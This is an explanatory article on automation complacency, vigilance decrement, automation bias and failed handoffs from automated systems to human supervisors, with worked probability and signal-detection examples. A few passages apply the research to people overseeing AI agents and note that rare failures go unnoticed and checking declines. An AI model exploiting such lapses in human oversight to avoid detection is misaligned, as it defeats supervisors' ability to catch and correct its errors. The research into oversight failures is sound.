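# Automation complacency and failed handoffs between AI systems and human supervisors

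## What a human backup is supposed to do

Automation complacency occurs when a person supervising an automated system checks it less than its risk of failure warrants, and so misses failures or notices them late. In a handoff, control passes from the machine back to that person. The handoff fails when the person takes control too late, handles it badly or never takes it. Both subjects belong to human factors, the field of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines.

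Complacency and failed handoffs matter because the makers of many automated systems count on a human supervisor to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Aircraft autopilots, power-plant controls and driver-assistance systems all work this way, and since 2025 many software agents built on AI models have too. The arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. It has also failed in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals.

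### From operator to supervisor

A person who runs a process by hand usually knows its state, because running it requires that knowledge. A driver looks at the road to steer, feels a crosswind through the wheel and corrects for it, and learns more about the car from each correction. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) describe this as a tight coupling of perception and movement in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*. Once the car steers itself, the driver loses some of those cues and has to watch deliberately for information that used to come from handling the car.

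Automation also changes the work itself. An operator in direct control plans, decides, selects responses and carries them out, whereas a supervisor scans sources of information and compares them with learned expectations. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) use this contrast to counter what researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one task from a person without changing the rest of the job.

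### The four steps of a rescue

If the automation fails and only the supervisor can prevent harm, the supervisor must notice the failure, understand it, choose an action, and carry it out in time. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, describes a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to estimate how often people will fail at a safety task. It uses a similar division into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination between teams where several must act together. If any function the task requires fails, the whole task fails.

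An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this adds up. Say that a supervisor notices 70% of failures, correctly understands 90% of those noticed, chooses the right action in 90% of the cases understood, and completes it in time in 80% of the cases that remain. Each figure is a conditional probability, meaning that it applies only to cases that have come through the earlier steps. The chance of a rescue is therefore their product:

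0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

The supervisor saves the situation in about 45% of cases, although each step succeeds at least 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 failures, the supervisor misses 300, misreads 70, chooses the wrong response to 63, and responds correctly but too late to 113. An alarm that made the supervisor notice every failure would raise the rescue rate only to about 65%.

Time has a separate term in the NRC method. Analysts estimate how much time the situation allows and how much the action requires, each as a range of likely values, and from these they calculate Pt, the probability that the time will not suffice. They write Pc for the probability that the person fails at one of the functions for some other reason. The overall probability of failure is

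1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

If slowness accounts for the whole loss in the last step of the example, Pc is 0.433 and Pt is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.546, matching the 55% of cases lost there. The separate term for time is useful because training and good displays can improve a person's judgement, but better judgement doesn't help someone who needs ten seconds to respond and has only three.

These probabilities are not fixed for a given person, so NRC analysts adjust them for 20 factors, including training, mental fatigue, time pressure, the quality of the displays and the familiarity of the situation. The machine's reliability can also affect them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers halve the number of failures, and that the supervisor, who now sees fewer of them, notices 40% instead of 70%. The rescue rate drops to about 26%. Unrescued failures then fall by about a third, rather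 than the half we would expect if the supervisor's performance stayed the same. The system is still safer than before, so a decline in human checking does not by itself show that an improvement to the machine was a mistake.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the later argument about human backups goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room, with some examples from the flight deck. She was concerned that automation meant to remove the problems of the human operator may enlarge them instead.

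A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which nobody may have planned any support. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over.

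Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments, published by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plant managers traditionally dealt with inattention by making the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

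Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor of an automated system "has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions one by one as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard a human should use to approve them.

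Good automatic control can also conceal a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller that keeps the level constant lets in more and more liquid, and the level looks normal until the inlet valve can open no further. Until then the leak is a silent failure, meaning that the system neither detects nor reports it. Bainbridge recommended that the automation also monitor for unusual movements of this sort, and that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

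Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

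Knowledge also fades without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Even an expert needs time to learn the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act within seconds doesn't have time for this and has to decide on minimal information.

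Her remedies varied with the speed of the failure and the cost of stopping. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have drilled on a realistic simulator. She also suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest spending on training, because its operators hardly ever have to step in.

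Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and on observation, not on an experiment of her own. One example was an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The half-hour limit comes from vigilance studies. She gave no figures for how often operators in working plants miss a fault, so her argument makes failure plausible but doesn't establish how common it is. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's essay, extends the argument from control rooms to office work that AI agents carry out while a person monitors them.

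### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

Driving is a useful example of the backup role because engineers have standardised it. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on all roads). NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes them in everyday language. The three levels that matter most for handoffs differ in who watches the road and who must respond when the automation cannot handle a situation.

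| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The car | The driver, the whole time | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The car | The driver, when the car signals |
| 4, high automation | The car, within a limited service area | The car | The car |

At Level 2 the driver supervises the system and must carry out all four steps of a rescue, starting with noticing the problem. At Level 3 the driver may look away, and the system detects when it has reached its limits. It then issues a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume control. At Level 4 no human needs to respond. The vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a safe state, for instance by stopping.

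The boundary at Level 3 is less clear than in the table. A driver may have to take over because of a mechanical fault unrelated to the automation. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a paper from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car industry's US trade body, concedes that the system may issue no request in these rare situations. The driver may also fail to respond to a request. For that case, ISO/SAE describe a last resort such as stopping in the lane, which is itself hazardous on a fast road. Merat and colleagues add that Level 3 is designed to relieve drivers of monitoring, but that in practice they may have to keep monitoring to some degree to respond well to a request.

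The levels describe duties, so under the standard, a driver who neglects to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver". An investigator who knows that a car was operating at Level 2 therefore knows who should have been watching, but not whether anyone was. Some researchers would rather abolish the supervising role than try to enforce it. According to *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), a literature survey, Banks and colleagues studied video of people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road and concluded that only two roles are viable for the driver, driving and not driving. Fewer than about 5% of the studies in the survey recommended avoiding the supervising role.

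Carmakers are also divided over whether to pursue Level 3 systems. Volkswagen began testing one in Hefei, China, in 2026 and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Mercedes and BMW have given up Level 3 for now (Autohaus, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*).

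### Four ways to fail as a supervisor

Researchers use four terms for what goes wrong with the person, and writers often mix them up.

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called vigilance decrement. The watching itself causes the decline, which can affect even someone who is trying hard.

Automation complacency, by contrast, concerns how often the supervisor checks. The definitions collected in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, generally share three conditions: a human monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some reasonable norm, and performs worse as a result. The norm is essential because a supervisor who checks as often as the risk warrants can still miss a fault through bad luck rather than complacency.

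Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithms in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of omission (missing a problem because the machine did not flag it) and errors of commission (wrongly doing what the machine advised). *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that bias and complacency overlap, since both involve too little monitoring.

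A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer know the situation well enough to act. The phrase goes back at least to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. Merat and colleagues call a driver who steers and monitors "in the loop", one who only monitors "on the loop", and one who has stopped monitoring "out of the loop". They treat these as points on a continuum.

Imagine an operator on the night shift at a waterworks where an automatic system adds chlorine to the water. The dosing pump fails, and the chlorine level begins to fall.

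- The operator has watched the reading since midnight, as instructed, and the drop fails to register. This is vigilance decrement.
- The system has run for two years without a fault, so the operator looks at the reading once an hour, although the risk calls for a look every ten minutes, and does paperwork in between. This is complacency.
- The operator sees the reading drift but does not test the water, because no alarm has sounded. This is automation bias.
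- An alarm sounds and the operator responds at once, but does not know how long the level has been falling or what the system has already done about it. This operator is out of the loop.

A louder alarm might have helped the operator who was tired or busy with paperwork, but it would do little for someone who hears it and doesn't know what the plant is doing.

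## Why attention to rare failures fades

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from research that began during the Second World War, when British aircrew patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and wanted to succeed, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field.

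Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's task, in which a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white dial in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 skips per half hour, or one in every 150 steps, while Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes. The longest watch lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews' monitoring work, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more gradually over the remaining 90 minutes.

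Participants who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely. Others received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert and expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference.

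Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared the results of 37 later studies. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, he found that performance fell quickly but only slightly, and that the decline was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving displays produced larger losses, which he assumed were due to tired eyes. Some of the decline on Mackworth's clock, with its moving pointer, may therefore have had little to do with attention. Teichner considered the data poor. No study met his original standards, and many researchers averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the part of the watch when performance changes fastest.

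### Failing to see and declining to report

A waterworks operator who misses a drop in chlorine may not have perceived it, or may have seen the reading dip and decided it was probably nothing. Signal detection theory, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent was urging vigilance researchers to use by 1961, offers a way to distinguish these cases.

Signal detection theory assumes that every event gives the observer an impression of some strength. Signals tend to give stronger impressions than non-signals, but the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports anything above it. A researcher can estimate both the overlap and the criterion from the hit rate H (the share of signals that the observer reports) and the false alarm rate F (the share of non-signals that the observer reports).

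Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A larger d′ means the observer can better distinguish signals from non-signals. A larger c means the observer needs stronger evidence before reporting a signal.

Suppose that during a watch the hit rate falls from 0.85 to 0.70, while the false alarm rate falls from 0.05 to 0.02. At the start,

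d′ = 1.036 − (−1.645) = 2.68 and c = −(1.036 − 1.645)/2 = 0.30

and at the end,

d′ = 0.524 − (−2.054) = 2.58 and c = −(0.524 − 2.054)/2 = 0.77

Sensitivity (d′) has barely changed, but the criterion for reporting a signal is much higher. If only the criterion had changed and d′ had stayed at 2.68, the hit rate would still have dropped to about 0.72. Reluctance to report therefore accounts for about 13 of the 15 percentage points lost. A clearer display helps someone who can no longer make out the signal, but someone who has become too cautious might do better with feedback or a lower penalty for false alarms.

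Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people miss more signals over time because they become less willing to report them (a rising criterion) or less able to detect them (falling sensitivity). According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a rising criterion and steady sensitivity that year, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found falling sensitivity among people watching for brief pauses in a moving clock hand. A 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman partly reconciled these findings. Listeners heard sounds 15 or 30 times a minute. Some had to pick out a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others a tone slightly louder than the usual one, which they had to remember. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, but sensitivity fell only among those judging loudness at the faster rate.

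See and colleagues challenged this account in 1995. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, including many slower tasks and tasks that didn't rely on memory.

That result is hard to interpret because people in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms, so the measured rate can hardly fall. If an observer's hit rate drops from 0.85 to 0.70 while the underlying false alarm rate drops from 0.002 to 0.00035, sensitivity (d′) stays at about 3.9. But with only 200 non-signals in each period, the researcher will probably record no false alarms in either, and will have to substitute the same small value for both rates. The calculated d′ then falls by 0.5, although only the criterion has changed.

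Thomson and colleagues tested this possibility in 2016. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. One group also saw lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as targets. The lures drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers analysed all the words together. When they compared only targets with lures, the criterion still rose but sensitivity held steady. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the theory and the methods in 2017, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature.

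Both formulas also assume that the observer is attentive throughout. Someone who starts with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, but whose attention then lapses for a fifth of the watch, will score 0.68 and 0.04. Those rates give a d′ of 2.22 and a c of 0.64, as if the observer had become both less sensitive and more cautious. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a method that estimates lapses separately and found lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses together. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a large set of existing data the next year, they found more lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. The review concludes that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

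### Explanations for the decline

Signal detection theory describes the decline without explaining it. One explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Frankenhaeuser and colleagues (1971), whose work *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarises, compared two three-hour tasks. In one, participants worked buttons, levers and pedals in response to a barrage of stimuli. In the other, they only watched for a light to become brighter. Adrenaline and noradrenaline rose in both. In a later experiment, self-rated fatigue more than doubled over a 40-minute watch. These results show that monitoring is not restful, but a task can be stressful without using up mental resources. Fisk and Schneider (1981) provided more direct support. They gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection was automatic and took little effort, and found that performance then stayed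 stable throughout the watch. It declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort.

The opposite explanation is underload, in which the watcher has too little to do and becomes less alert. If that is right, a busier display should help. Adams and colleagues asked people to monitor between 6 and 36 sources, any of which might produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline in detection over several hours, although participants missed many signals throughout. Jerison (1963) used only three displays and found that detection worsened from the first signal onward. Loeb and colleagues (1987) found that extra mental work helps up to a fairly low level and then does harm. Rest breaks don't settle the question either, because they could help by replenishing a depleted resource or by relieving boredom.

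A third possibility is that supervisors' minds wander from the task. For *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian had 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, and intervene whenever the drone was about to hit one. In one session the autopilot chose wrongly at 40% of the obstacle clusters, and in another at 7%. About every two minutes, the participants reported where their attention had just been. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of the reports in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. During such thoughts, participants' pupils were smaller and they rated the task as less demanding.

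The error rate had no detectable effect on how often people's minds wandered, although they trusted the worse autopilot less. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that minds drift with time even when people have good reason to watch the machine, so mind wandering is at least partly separate from the tendency to check reliable machines less. The person's task may matter more. In their earlier review, Gouraud and colleagues describe Casner and Schooler's simulator study of pilots on the approach to landing. Under higher levels of automation, pilots who didn't have to interact with the system were more inclined to think about unrelated matters than to plan the rest of the flight.

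None of these explanations accounts for all the evidence, and more than one can be true at once. People may let their minds wander because they are bored, or because watching is tiring and they want relief.

### When signals are rare from the start

Some of the decline may come from people learning how rarely signals occur. As Teichner complained, participants typically practise with frequent signals and are then tested with much rarer ones. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and concluded that people begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer until they make about as many reports as there are signals. *The vigilance decrement* sets out this account, in which observers reasonably adapt to a quiet environment by adopting a higher criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before reporting a signal. As a result, they also miss more of the signals that do occur.

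People miss rare targets much more often than common ones, even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, in a task resembling X-ray screening of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's group later reported it in newly trained airport screeners, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported it in radiologists reading mammograms.

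When a machine improves, its supervisor may catch a smaller share of its failures and still miss fewer in total. At Wolfe's rates, people searching 10,000 images would miss 350 of 5,000 targets at the highest prevalence, but only 30 of 100 at the lowest. Someone approving an AI agent's commands could plausibly show a similar effect if nearly all the commands are harmless.

Expectations can also help the observer. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experimenters who found that people trained with frequent signals detected more of them in later tests, even when signals had become rare. This gives some support to planting test signals among real ones.

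### Does the same thing happen at work?

A skilled operator in a control room has a richer task than someone watching a pointer. The operator knows which readings matter, can anticipate when trouble is likely, and often has other work to do between checks. Laboratory participants are usually novices who attend for a session or two. Adams's results with complex displays and Fisk and Schneider's with practised observers both suggest that the decline would be smaller among professionals. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, acknowledge this objection and accept that experienced operators can compensate in some settings.

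A recent review of research in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings found that performance consistently deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. Lifeguards' detection declined after as little as five minutes of continuous watching. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers affected how much it declined, but none of them prevented it. In an older experiment by Johnson and McMenemy (1989), soldiers became slower to spot pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops during three hours of simulated sentry duty in a foxhole. The experimenters recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less.

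This is good evidence that trained people are not immune, but Sharpe and colleagues sometimes overstate it. They cite effect sizes above 0.70, measured as partial eta squared, as evidence that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. This measure excludes variation due to other factors in the analysis, which can include stable differences between people, so it can be high even when time explains a much smaller share of the total. They also cite radiologists who were slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, and navy personnel whose attention lapsed more often when they slept badly. Those findings are about fatigue and lost sleep, which would impair even an operator who had just begun to watch.

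Sharpe and colleagues suspect that the limit on sustained attention is biological and that training or motivation can't remove it, though they concede that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil substantially reduce the decline but don't eliminate it. The researchers would prefer employers to rotate staff and redesign monitoring jobs rather than train people to watch for longer. They write that the field has no agreed standard for how long a person should monitor continuously.

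## Why reliable automation is checked less

Rotating staff helps a tired supervisor more than a rested one who has other work to do and oversees a machine that almost never fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how many failures the rested supervisor can miss.

### Three jobs at once

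Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft on target, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that normally corrected abnormal engine gauge readings. When the system failed to correct one, no alarm sounded, and the participant had to notice the reading and correct it by hand.

There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. On its high setting, the automation corrected 14 and left 2 to the participant. On its low setting, it corrected 9 and left 7. Some participants had the same setting throughout four half-hour sessions, while for others it switched every ten minutes. Participants whose setting switched caught about four in five of the automation's failures, compared with about one in three for those whose setting stayed the same. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

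It made little difference whether the constant reliability was high or low. People whose automation failed seven times every ten minutes had good reason to watch it, so the experiment suggests they became inattentive because its reliability never changed, not because it was high. The effect also depended on people having other work to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. Vigilance decrement alone can't explain that pattern.

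Real supervisors see far fewer failures than this. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman used a similar simulation in which the automation failed only once in half an hour, either early or late. About half the people who were also steering and managing fuel noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came late. Nearly everyone who only had to watch the gauges noticed it.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced “Complacency”*, repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 newcomers and an eye tracker. People whose automation's reliability stayed high again missed the most failures. Unlike in 1993, people whose automation's reliability stayed low did about as well as those for whom it varied, so the level of reliability seemed to matter. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original in some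 detail they could not determine. With only six people in each condition, chance could also have contributed.

When every group faced the same rate of two failures per ten minutes, people who had also been through periods when the automation failed more often still detected far more failures than people who had not. The rarity of failures therefore doesn't fully explain why people miss them. Recent experience of the automation failing seems to keep people checking it.

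Missed failures can also make a machine seem more reliable than it is. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants had ten seconds to correct a gauge. If they didn't, the computer reset it without telling them they had missed a failure. At the high setting, someone who caught a third of the failures would notice two of the six that occurred in half an hour.

### Advice that replaces looking

According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers by 2000 knew a good deal about when complacency occurs but had little theory to explain it. The paper offered a computer model of the process. Researchers now most often cite the explanation in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which traces both complacency and automation bias largely to how people divide their attention.

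In their model, a person's attitude to automation, the machine's record and the current workload together determine how much attention the person shifts from the automated task to the manual ones. The person then looks at the underlying data less often, or looks without taking it in. The machine is usually right, which encourages the person to check even less. If the person notices a failure, they trust the machine less and start checking more again. If the machine fails while the person is paying too little attention, a supervisor of a system that acts by itself misses the failure, while someone using a system that gives advice may make an error of commission or omission.

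Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of mistake in 1999. Student volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, and half of them had a computer aid that pointed out events on the instruments and recommended responses. The instruments were always correct, and participants knew this. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out. Those without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, so the events were not hard to see. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, participants followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

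Professional pilots make these mistakes too. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine indications remained normal. All of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered further signs of fire that had never appeared. Shutting it down may have been reasonable, since an airliner can usually fly on its remaining engine and ignoring a real fire could be fatal, but the false memories are harder to defend. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which pilots could choose whether to let an automatic system do a sorting task for them. A third of them kept using it throughout a period when it was failing.

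Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that practice doesn't eliminate complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Experiencing failures may help more than hearing about them. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some of them encountered a few wrong diagnoses during training, and they later checked more of the relevant readings than the others did before accepting the computer's advice. Nobody in either group checked everything they needed to. The people who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least, but they were few, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the extra checking would prevent bad decisions.

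*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar reliance on advice from an AI model. Researchers gave people the 122 test questions on which the model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the questions it got right. The same help brought no meaningful gain on the questions it got wrong, where participants adopted its answer more often than not. Some of them would presumably have got these questions wrong anyway, so the result is weaker evidence of automation bias than the 1999 experiment, in which people without the aid hardly missed anything. It is still a concern for a system that calls on people only when the model is unsure, because those people need to disagree with the model more often than not.

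### When a check is worth making

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove that a person checked too little. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some signals. To show complacency, a researcher therefore has to work out the best checking strategy and compare the person's checking with it. Moray later contrasted complacency with the opposite mistake, scepticism, in which a person checks too much and neglects other work.

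For a single check, the rule is simple. Checking pays when

probability of failure × avoidable loss > cost of the check

A check is worth making when the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the value of the supervisor's time. Suppose a check takes $2 worth of time and catching a failure saves $1,000. If the machine fails once in 100 cases, the check saves $10 on average, and the supervisor should make it. If the machine fails once in 10,000 cases, the check saves only 10 cents on average, and the supervisor should spend the time on something else. But if a failure would cost $1 million, the check saves $100 on average even at the lower failure rate.

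A supervisor who watches a continuous process has to decide how often to look. Say that each look costs c, failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, and an undetected failure does k dollars of damage per hour. If the supervisor looks every T hours, a failure will go unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total hourly cost is

c/T + λkT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c/(λk))

Take a waterworks operator for whom a look costs $1 and an undetected failure costs $200 an hour. If the equipment fails once in 100 hours, the operator should look every hour. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, the best interval is ten hours. The failure rate has fallen a hundredfold, but the interval has grown only tenfold, because each failure now lasts longer before anyone sees it. An investigator who arrives after such a failure may find that nobody had looked at the reading for nine hours, and may call the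 operator complacent for following the cheapest schedule. (If the damage is slight for an hour and then suddenly severe, the formula doesn't apply and the operator must look more often.)

Supervisors also have to know the failure rate, and a good record is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. If a machine runs 1,000 times without a fault, supervisors can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 faultless runs. Somebody would also have to check those runs, since a failure that nobody notices looks like a success.

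The calculation changes again when the supervisor doesn't bear the loss. Suppose a clerk approves automated payments, and a wrong payment costs the customer $1,000 but only gets the clerk into some trouble with a manager, equivalent to losing $20. If 1 in 100 payments is wrong, checking a payment is worth about $10 to everyone together but only 20 cents to the clerk. The check takes $2 of the clerk's working time, so it is rational for the clerk to skip it, even though that is bad for the customer.

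An employer could try to correct this by penalising missed errors, but the penalty must grow as the machine improves. If the machine fails once in 100 cases, the clerk must stand to lose more than $200 per missed error for checking to be worthwhile. At one failure in 10,000, that figure rises to $20,000. For rare and very costly failures, paying people for the checking itself or making each check cheaper may be more practical. A supervisor may therefore be blameless under Moray and Inagaki's argument, but this does not excuse the organisation that set the workload and the incentives.

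### Does complacency explain anything?

An investigator who infers complacency from a missed failure and then uses complacency to explain the miss is reasoning in a circle. The explanation can also be unfair, because the real fault may lie in the system's design. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an essay by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". Some official language can encourage such blame. Gawron quotes the definition of complacency used by the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots report incidents in confidence, and it begins with "self-satisfaction".

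Researchers can avoid circular reasoning about complacency by measuring how often people check the automation separately from whether they catch its failures. Bagheri and Jamieson did this with an eye tracker. Participants whose automation was constantly highly reliable went longer between looks at the gauges, and across all participants, those with longer gaps tended to detect fewer failures (a correlation of −0.57). Complacency, measured as less frequent checking, helps explain the missed failures because the study could have found that people looked just as often and still missed them.

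Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless doubted that these people were complacent. They expected complacency to set in after long experience of a reliable machine, but the difference in how often the groups looked grew for the first half hour and then shrank. People whose automation was always highly reliable also trusted it no more than the others did, and had the least confidence in their own monitoring. The finding on trust is weak because, as the researchers acknowledge, the test had little power to detect a difference. Individuals who trusted the automation more did tend to look less often and detect fewer failures.

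*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimal rate of checking against which complacency can be judged. In its model, the best strategy for the simulation was the same at every level of reliability. People whose automation had constantly high reliability strayed further from that strategy than the others, but they improved over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency. That conclusion assumes that complacency grows. If the word simply means checking too little, these people seem to have been complacent at first and to have become less so.

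Whether someone checked too little can also depend on which reasonable model of harm is used. Under the waterworks formula, someone whose automation leaves two failures every ten minutes should look about half as often as someone whose automation leaves seven. The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, but in the simulation a failure counted as a miss after ten seconds and did no more harm. Complacency is even harder to prove outside the laboratory, where nobody has agreed on how to measure the harm.

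Incident reports suggest that people often fail to monitor because other work competes for their attention. Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 reports from 1986 to 1992 in which pilots had lost track of their situation. Failure to monitor was the most common error, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason. Pilots choose what to report and may be more willing to admit to being busy than to relying too much on automation, but the pattern fits the 1993 finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do.

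*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the concern to people who supervise AI agents and states it more starkly: "Oversight degrades the overseer." As a claim about attention, this goes further than the simulator evidence, where either a change in the machine's reliability or a lighter workload was enough to keep detection high. The paper proposes, among other things, measuring how people behave when they oversee an agent. An employer could then notice a decline in checking before a failure exposed it.

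### Are some people more complacent than others?

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire in 1993 to measure a person's general tendency towards complacency, and researchers still use it. In one item, respondents report whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. As Merritt and colleagues point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, such items mostly measure trust in technology. Someone may trust cash machines for good reasons and still check an autopilot carefully.

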